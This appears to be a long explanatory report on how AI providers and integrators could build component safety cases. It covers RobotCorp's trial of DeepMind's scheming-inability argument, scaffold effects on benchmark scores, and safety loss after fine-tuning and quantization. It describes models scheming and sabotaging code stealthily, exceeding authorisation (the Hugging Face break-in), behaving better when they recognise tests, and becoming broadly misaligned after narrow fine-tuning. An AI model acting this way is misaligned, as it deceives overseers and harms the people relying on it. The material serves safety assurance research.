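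*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a customer could reuse this argument. Its example is RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories and biology labs. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to speed up software development with a coding agent that runs on Gemini 2.5. The company already has an adequate safety case for code written by people, so the paper had to cover only the new ways an agent could cause harm.

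Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the scenario for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the developer of the method being tested. They played both the expert who writes the safety case and the manager who has to make a decision based on it. The exercise was mainly a test of that method, which checks whether decision-makers understand what they approve, but it began with an attempt to use DeepMind's argument as a component safety case.

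The attempt failed for three reasons, which correspond neatly to the assumption, the guarantee and the proof that a component meets its contract.

DeepMind made its claim for internal deployment and assumed Google's oversight. RobotCorp can buy the model but not that oversight. A model needs stealth only if somebody is watching, so a clumsy schemer could succeed in a firm with weak checks. Barrett and colleagues therefore think DeepMind's inability argument was in fact a control argument, one that relies on measures around the model to prevent harm.

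The guarantee was also far too weak for RobotCorp. DeepMind promised the absence of "severe harm" without defining it, so the external reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. RobotCorp cannot accept a loss above $10 million, a single death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of its products. If a robot crushed one worker, RobotCorp would fail its own requirement, but DeepMind's guarantee would still hold. A different definition from the reviewers would hardly help, since DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harms as ones that significantly harm humanity.

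Finally, nobody had established that the model met even this contract, because objections from both DeepMind's researchers and the reviewers remained unanswered. One was that severe harm may not require exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but they show that a single accepted change can be enough to cause such damage, which makes it hard to believe that exceptional stealth is necessary.

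RobotCorp might have repaired the assumption by copying Google's oversight if DeepMind had described it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no clear description of the system or its surroundings. The six reviewers, who each worked about a day a week for three months, could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell which teams would use it, whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether DeepMind had based any decision on the argument or published it purely as research. DeepMind had not offered the argument to customers, so RobotCorp's difficulties do not mean that DeepMind failed by its own standard.

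The RobotCorp team ended up requiring very little of the model. It capped the probability of unacceptable harm over three months at 1 in 10,000 and allotted half of this to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. To protect against scheming, the team would rely mainly on physical limits on the robots and checks on code before it reached a product. It assumed that the agent would write code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. The team kept DeepMind's argument as extra support but expected to remove it from the next version.

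This case is a draft. The team had no evidence yet that the new controls would work and had not derived the figure of 1 in 10,000, so it changed the manager's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the safety work. Stephen Barrett led both the trial and the earlier review, so they are not independent criticisms of DeepMind. But the mismatches of scope and threshold hardly depend on his judgement, since anyone can see them by comparing DeepMind's claim with what a robot maker needs.

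### Cannot, will not, or rarely does

A provider could guarantee that its model is incapable of some harm, that the model is disposed not to cause it, or that the model misbehaves no more often than a measured rate. (A control guarantee reaches customers only as far as the provider runs the controls itself, for instance by filtering requests on its own servers.)

To establish inability, a provider has to show that every route to the harm requires some ability that the model lacks, even with the tools and memory that customers may add. This would be very useful to integrators because it would hold on any ward and in any factory, but the argument tends to stop holding as the model improves. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, as the external reviewers point out, so DeepMind is working to add abilities that its argument requires the model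 to lack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Barrett and colleagues cite the stealth and awareness in that incident as a reason to expect that inability arguments will no longer work for the most capable systems. An integrator with a modest task, such as reading weights from notes, might still do well to choose a weaker model whose inability is easier to show.

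A guarantee that a model is disposed not to cause harm could still hold as the model becomes more capable, because it does not depend on the model being unable to cause harm. The evidence about disposition so far comes largely from observing models in simulations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the boundaries it has been given. To offer a guarantee, the provider would also have to show that good behaviour carries over to deployments that nobody simulated, and that the model does not behave better because it recognises a test. A more capable model may recognise tests more easily, and its rare lapses can do more damage. Barrett and colleagues know of no component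 safety case that rests on alignment.

In practice, providers combine several kinds of claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may notice evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes. Only one sub-claim, about a page long, specifically addresses harm from use outside the company. Anthropic considers such harm less likely than harm from internal use and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The long appendix on monitoring concerns internal use. A real company in RobotCorp's position that used this argument would probably have the same problem with assumptions as RobotCorp.

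These judgements are also hard to use in a calculation, because an integrator can't multiply a verbal rating by the failure rate of a robot's emergency stop. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". The September card for Opus 5.5 rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

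A measured rate can go into such a calculation without the provider having to explain why the model misbehaves, but showing that a rate is low can take a lot of testing. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. A hospital integrator who wants to know that the model misreads fewer than 1 weight in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 notes without an error, which is a few days' work. RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 40,000 is for a whole three-month deployment, so demonstrating it directly would take about 120,000 deployments without a failure, or 30,000 years of use by one company.

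Failure rates are suited to failures that are common enough to count, so a promise about rare disasters needs further argument. A rate also applies only to the conditions of the test, and even small changes in those conditions can alter it. If the model becomes more capable and takes on longer and more important tasks, the harm per failure can rise while the rate stays the same.

### Safety application conditions

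Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI providers ship a component safety justification with each model, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do. Its core would be a set of safety application conditions, a term they take from railway signalling. These are the explicit assumptions under which the provider's claim holds and the obligations it places on the integrator.

The provider would add an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, so integrators don't have to work this out from the outside. It would also publish its capability test results in a form that helps integrators decide how strong an opponent their controls must withstand. RobotCorp's team had to assume an agent at least as good as its best reviewer. With usable test results, the team could have justified a weaker assumption or discovered that it needed a stronger one.

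For a coding agent, a provider might guarantee that a named model version introduces a listed type of security flaw in at most 1 in 500 changes (an invented figure). The conditions might specify the scaffold, the programming languages and the agent's permissions, and require the integrator to repeat a set of tests whenever any of them changes. RobotCorp's draft already contains such a rule. Its claims about checking code apply to a specified model version, scaffold and permission set. After any update, the agent may propose changes to the product but may not merge them until it has passed the tests again.

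According to Barrett and colleagues, no frontier developer currently supplies component safety cases to its customers. Providers have reasons to hesitate. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses would also help attackers, so the provider and integrator might have to keep some of it confidential between them. And a provider that guaranteed at most 1 flaw in 500 changes would take on a responsibility that "as is" terms are designed to avoid. But if providers supply nothing, every integrator has to build and justify its own controls for the same model, and the RobotCorp trial suggests that this is hard even for people who know safety engineering.

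### Working backwards from the goal

An integrator need not wait for a provider's offer. It can use the contract quotient to calculate what the missing part would have to guarantee. Let (A, G) be the contract for the whole system and (A₁, G₁) the contract of the existing part, with each guarantee again including the runs outside its assumption. In Incer Romeo's formula, the missing part has the contract

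A₂ = A ∩ G₁

G₂ = (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)

The missing part may assume whatever the system may assume and whatever the existing part guarantees. Under those conditions, it must achieve the system's goal and satisfy the existing part's assumption.

In the hospital assistant, the existing part is the dose calculator, which needs a number between 2 and 150, and the missing part is a language model that reads the patient's weight from free-text notes. The integrator wants every patient between 2 and 150 kg whose notes contain a weight to get a dose within 10% of 10 mg per kilogram. The model may assume that the notes contain the weight and that the calculator multiplies correctly. It must return a number between 2 and 150 that is within 10% of the true weight in kilograms. For a 20 kg child, it may return any number from 18 to 22, so returning the weight in pounds, 44, would violate the contract.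 For a 145 kg patient, the 10% margin extends to 159.5, but the calculator's limit reduces the permitted range to 130.5 to 150. The integrator has derived this requirement without knowing how the model works, and can test any provider's model against it.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied the same idea to an aircraft that steers itself along the ground. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Nobody can write down which pixels should produce which estimate, so the researchers left the network out and used software to analyse the rest of the system. Their aim was to find the weakest condition on a network's sequence of outputs that would keep the aircraft safe. Engineers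 can also use this condition to monitor the network during taxiing, or to derive requirements for training and testing.

A toy version shows what such a condition can look like. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline and leaves the taxiway if it gets three steps to either side. The network reports its estimate of the aircraft's position as "left", "centre" or "right". The controller moves the aircraft one step right after "left", one step left after "right", and not at all after "centre". The aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline then equals the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports, so it stays on the taxiway as long as this difference stays between −2 and 2. The network can make any number of mistakes as long as the difference stays in this range, and a monitor can check this by counting reports, without observing the taxiway. If wind can also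 push the aircraft, the count no longer gives its position, and the network has to detect the drift. The requirement on the network therefore depends on the aircraft's surroundings.

This is much harder to do for RobotCorp's coding agent. The toy network has three possible outputs, but the agent writes programs, and whether a line of code is dangerous can depend on thousands of other lines and on the robot that runs them. The aircraft's controller follows known rules, while RobotCorp's existing parts include human reviewers and checking software whose effectiveness nobody had measured. The formula also requires the existing parts to keep their guarantees whatever the missing part does, as long as their own assumptions hold. Barrett and colleagues note that the agent's descriptions of its changes can steer the reviewers' attention, and that some of the evidence of safety comes from tests written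 by the agent, which is the system being examined.

RobotCorp can still do a rough version of the calculation with probabilities. Suppose the physical limits on its robots fail to contain 1 harmful change in 100 (this figure and the provider's guarantee below are invented). If the provider promises nothing, RobotCorp has to assume that the agent will attempt sabotage. To stay below 1 in 40,000, its checks on code may then miss at most 1 attempt in 400. If the provider could guarantee that the chance of an attempt during the three months is at most 1 in 100, the checks could miss 1 in 4. This assumes that the two layers fail independently and that the agent makes at most one attempt, so a persistent agent would require stricter checks.

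On these figures, the provider's guarantee would reduce the share of sabotage attempts that RobotCorp's checks have to catch from 99.75% to 75%. Supporting the guarantee at 95% confidence would take about 300 three-month deployments without an attempt, which a provider with thousands of customers could collect. But those customers would have to be able to recognise an attempt, because a deployment in which the agent hid its sabotage would count as one without an attempt.

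## How test conditions change a model's safety scores

Before measuring how often a model fails, evaluators decide how to word the instructions, whether the model picks an answer from a list or writes its own, which tools it can use, how many tries it gets and what counts as a failure. Anyone who quotes the resulting score for a real product is assuming, often without saying so, that each of these decisions also fits that product.

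An integrator's product is unlikely to match all of the provider's test conditions. A provider might test how well its model reads patients' notes by sending each note in a single call. A hospital integrator's scaffold, the software around the model, might cut a long note into pieces, send them to separate calls and merge the results. Only another test can show whether the same model does equally well in that scaffold.

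### Six models in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran such a test on six models in the versions available in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The models answered questions from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the right response is then "unknown". TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model simply agrees with a user who has strong opinions. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and contains 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should not. The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice.

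Each model received each question in four setups. The last column gives the share of responses that counted as safe, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Setup | What happens to a question | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in up to five rounds and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
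| Map-reduce | One call splits the question into parts, separate "worker" calls answer the parts, and a final call combines them | 68.6% |

These figures are based on 60,112 scored responses. Gringras collected 62,808 but excluded, among others, 2,000 answers to sycophancy questions that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Including them would have silently violated the study's assumption about which model it was testing.

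Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds each changed it by no more than 2 points, the margin Gringras had chosen in advance for calling two setups equivalent.

That equivalence gives an integrator little assurance, because it is based on averages and some individual scores changed substantially. On BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, the multi-agent setup cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. With minimal instructions, no model's BBQ accuracy changed by more than 4 points. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, Mistral's fell from 88.7% to 66.7%, and the six models together answered "unknown" far more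 often when the passage contained the answer. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA accuracy from 69.0% to 87.7%. A contract that assumed "a scaffold with a critic" without specifying the critic's instructions would therefore omit a condition that can raise or lower accuracy by about 20 points.

The models also responded differently to the same scaffold. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average of the five remaining models by only 0.4 points. But the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% when called directly to 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. An integrator with only the average would expect almost no change with either model.

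Gringras's possible explanation is that when the call that splits the question leaves out the user's politics, values and opinions, the workers have no user views to agree with. Opus's sub-questions mentioned such details for 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4's for 25.8%. Opus resisted in only 18.7% of the cases where its sub-questions mentioned them, compared with 46.0% of the other cases. The explanation remains a hypothesis because Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the items with mentions may differ from the rest in other ways.

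### How the answer options disappeared

Most of the damage from map-reduce was on two multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, and BBQ. In an invented example, a question asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum and lists four options. The splitting call might turn it into "How does the body digest gum?" and "How long does digestion take?" Each worker receives only its sub-question and writes a free-form answer. The final call receives the original question and the options, but it has to match those options to answers that the workers wrote without them.

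Gringras logged the calls to find out where the options went. They appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call (some questions had no options to begin with), but in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

He then put the options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200.

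| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

This recovered 91% of Opus's loss, 40% of GPT-5.2's and none of Llama 4's. The missing options therefore explain much of the fall for some models, though the added note may also have contributed to the recovery.

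The benchmark score assumed that the model would see the whole question. Map-reduce broke this assumption without any visible sign, since the same question went in and a choice from the same list came out. The dose calculator had the same problem, because weights in pounds looked like ordinary weights. The name "map-reduce" wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because map-reduce scaffolds differ in what they show the workers. In the version from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, LangChain's version lost 4 points and Gringras's lost 28.

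### Format and scoring

To isolate the effect of format, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions, both with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% for sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. Removing the list changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, but the direction varied, so no fixed correction can convert a multiple-choice score into an open-ended one.

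The question format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models on the multiple-choice version, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus. On the open-ended version Opus led, with 75.0% against 60.0%. Nurses will mostly type questions without a list of answers, so the hospital integrator should probably give more weight to the open-ended scores.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, and a lenient judge would raise those scores. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a difference between two ways of measuring, not as proof that the models behave more safely without a list of answers to choose from.

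Other scoring decisions also mattered. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Under ReAct, Gemini's score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and rose by 0.6 points if they were left out. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the average score improved by 8.4 points under map-reduce, largely because models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests (83.2%, down from 94.4%). A hospital would want separate figures for refusing harmless requests and failing to refuse harmful ones.

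The study's limits affect how far an integrator can apply it. It uses bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal as stand-ins for safety, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question does not harm anyone. Gringras did not test whether scaffolds change the results of evaluations for scheming or for help with weapons. The scaffolds were also simple and lacked the document retrieval and external tools of a commercial product. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the effect of map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

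The exact figures probably won't carry over to newer models or other scaffolds, but a few examples of a score changing a lot while the model stays the same are enough to justify testing each configuration separately. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. An integrator, however, deploys one model in one scaffold, and its results could resemble Opus's or Llama 4's.

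### Memory between moves and repeated tries

The setup can matter just as much for tests of ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to its provider's features. In the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but it never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one. Knowing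 the effort setting is therefore of little use without knowing what the model could remember.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI holds that benchmarks always measure the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize defends a common setup as the fair way to compare providers, but it now reports both results with labels. Still, a score is easily quoted without its label. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9% and doesn't name the setup.

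The right score to use depends on the argument it has to support. An integrator whose software discards the model's reasoning between calls should expect performance closer to the lower score. But a provider arguing that a model cannot cause some harm, as DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, should use the higher score, because some customer will build the scaffold that brings out the ability.

The number of tries makes a similar difference. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every variant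 in a family.

A programmer who can run the code and discard bad attempts may care most about the 100% figure. A ward that relies on the assistant for every patient needs a measure closer to the 85.8% figure. Neither is an estimate of the error rate on that ward, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

### When the model recognises a test

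Evaluators can choose the format and the number of tries, but they can't control whether the model realises it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it realises this, relying on its score means assuming that it will behave equally well when it believes the consequences are real.

OpenAI's announcement reports a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* says models' awareness of being evaluated is a reason to doubt OpenAI's evidence. It discusses a "honeypot" test in which OpenAI took difficult hacking problems and placed a second flag (the piece of text that proves success) in the software running the test. A model that respects its limits and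 a model that suspects a trap will both leave that flag alone, so they get the same test result.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only (1 − q)n of n tests provide any evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. If it passes all n, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in situations it takes to be real rises from about 3/n to

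3 / ((1 − q)n)

With 3,000 clean tests and q = 0, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, the limit is 1 in 100, and if it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit. Recognising tests mainly affects promises about a model's disposition. Errors of ability, such as misreading bad handwriting, presumably happen whether or not the model suspects a test.

Measuring q is difficult. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may respond to its circumstances without mentioning them. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (*Context Over Content*, 2026) found this in models that grade other models' answers. They gave three such judges the same 1,520 responses and varied one sentence about the consequences of the grades. When DeepSeek-R1 read that high scores would lead to the graded model's deployment, the share of subtly harmful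 responses it marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of 4,560 of its reasoning records found no mention of the consequences.

That fall was the largest of 72 comparisons, most of which showed smaller shifts towards leniency. The experiment also studied judges, not models under test. It still gives evaluators a reason not to treat silence in the reasoning as proof that q is zero. An integrator may be able to lower q by testing on records of its own past traffic, which should resemble real use more than an invented scenario does.

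### What to report with a score

Much of the necessary reporting is routine work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of an independent testing firm, already covers general test parameters, prompt templates, the rules for extracting answers and the model that checks them. For a safety score to serve as the guarantee in a contract, the provider would have to state at least these conditions:

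- **Model and settings:** the exact version that answered, the reasoning effort, the randomness setting and the limit on output length. A change to the weights calls for new tests.
- **Inputs:** where the test cases came from, how the evaluator selected them, and whether any came from an attacker.
- **Instructions and format:** the full text that reached the model in every call, including any list of answers.
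- **Scaffold:** how the software splits and combines work, what the model remembers between calls, which tools it has, and which safeguards and checks were running.
- **Attempts:** how many tries the model had, and whether one success was enough or every try had to succeed.
- **Scoring:** what counted as a failure, who or what judged it and under which instructions, and how unreadable answers and refusals counted.
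- **Test recognition:** how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, how the evaluator looked for them, and whether the model behaved differently when it did.
- **Precision:** the number of independent cases and the margin of error, with separate results for each kind of failure.

A provider can't run its tests in every customer's scaffold, but it can supply the test cases and scoring software along with the score. The hospital integrator could then run the same tests on the finished assistant and use its own result wherever its setup differs from the provider's.

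## What happens to a guarantee when the model is modified

A provider tests its model before release, but many integrators then modify it so that it suits their work or runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose the hospital integrator downloads an open model, trains it further on old patient notes and compresses it to fit the ward's computers. The provider measured how often the original model refuses harmful requests, and nobody has repeated that measurement on the ward's copy.

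### Three kinds of modification

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as notes paired with good summaries, and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. LoRA, a popular method that needs relatively little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them.

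Quantization stores each weight less precisely. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds every weight to one of 16 values. If the values for some group of weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. This shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 GB in the usual 16-bit format to about 4 GB.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, often on text the teacher generated. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

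In contract terms, each method produces a new component. Let M be the set of runs the original model can produce and M′ the set for the modified one. If M meets the contract (A, G), then M′ is certain to meet it too when

M′ ∩ A ⊆ M

that is, when the modified model, under the assumed conditions, does nothing that the original could not have done. An engineer can sometimes prove this for an ordinary program. It is little help with a language model, which could produce almost any text. Two models with the same possible answers may give the harmful one 1% and 30% of the time, so the provider's old rate lapses and somebody has to measure a new one.

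### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Early evidence that this matters came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with the worst rating.

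| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The damage was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. Adding refusal examples to the training data helped only up to a point. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 the rate was still 22.1%. A small number of deliberately harmful examples did far more damage than either collection.

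### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers containing security flaws that the user had not requested and the answers did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

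Two control models did not misbehave in this way. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the misbehaving model had picked up the malicious intent implied by the unrequested flaws. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggests that the fault spreads because a general tendency to misbehave fits the bad examples better, and is more stable, than a fault confined to one subject.

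The effect is real, but most of the models tested did not show it consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions selected for their interesting results, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained one version of each of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of two training runs.

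Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. When the rate of a behaviour goes from r to r′, its score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the training used up. A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, scores 0.4. Average scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models, which is encouraging, although LoRA reaches less of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture and may simply have had less effect on it.

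These averages hide differences between behaviours. Gemma-4-31B had a low average but scored 0.425 on deception. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from 2025, yet the score for discrimination was 0.18. A provider that guaranteed a low "misalignment rate" after fine-tuning would have to list the behaviours it had counted.

Domingues and colleagues also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these scored near zero, so harmless training does not always do the damage that Qi and colleagues measured. The two experiments used different models, data and training methods, so an integrator with a clean dataset can't tell which result to expect.

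### Repairs that hide the fault

One defence is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the misbehaviour usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered its task. In 5 of the 7 affected training runs, they could stop before the misbehaviour appeared and keep at least 90% of the new skill.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested methods that a provider could build into its own fine-tuning service. One method penalises the model for drifting from the original's answers, which in effect pushes M′ to stay close to M. It reduced misalignment, but it also prevented the model from learning an exercise in which arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 30% accuracy on that exercise, while the penalised model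 scored zero. A customer who fine-tunes wants M′ to differ from M in some respects, and the penalty discourages those changes along with the unwanted ones.

The recommended method mixes 5% good examples into the customer's data, choosing ones to which a misaligned model assigns a much lower probability than an aligned model does. After training on subtly bad medical advice, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions, compared with 1.48% when the good examples were included. Even with those examples, the model gave bad answers to about half of the medical questions, so a hospital whose archive contains bad advice would still have to remove it.

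A good result on general questions may also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, always in a fish dish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the model had to answer in a code template.

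Further training on good data works better than dilution, but it may not remove the misalignment completely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which calls the whole effect brittle, reports that about 40 good examples were enough to sharply reduce a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples, and 0.41% of its answers in the code template were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

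Relying on a clean retest score from ordinary questions assumes that the prompts in deployment won't resemble the bad part of the training data. In the hospital, almost every prompt will resemble the training data, because the integrator trained the model on patient notes and uses it to read them. The integrator's retest should therefore include general questions laid out like patient notes.

### Compression

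Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by third parties who check only whether the copy is still capable. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that check is enough to ensure safety, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In the worst case, a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B refused harmful requests 68 percentage points less often than the original, while its text-quality score rose.

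The table gives the largest change in refusal rate for each format. Another language model classified which responses were refusals. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit compression methods, and the other rows list formats for running models on personal computers.

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 |
| 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 |
| 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 |
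| 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 |
| 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 51.4 |

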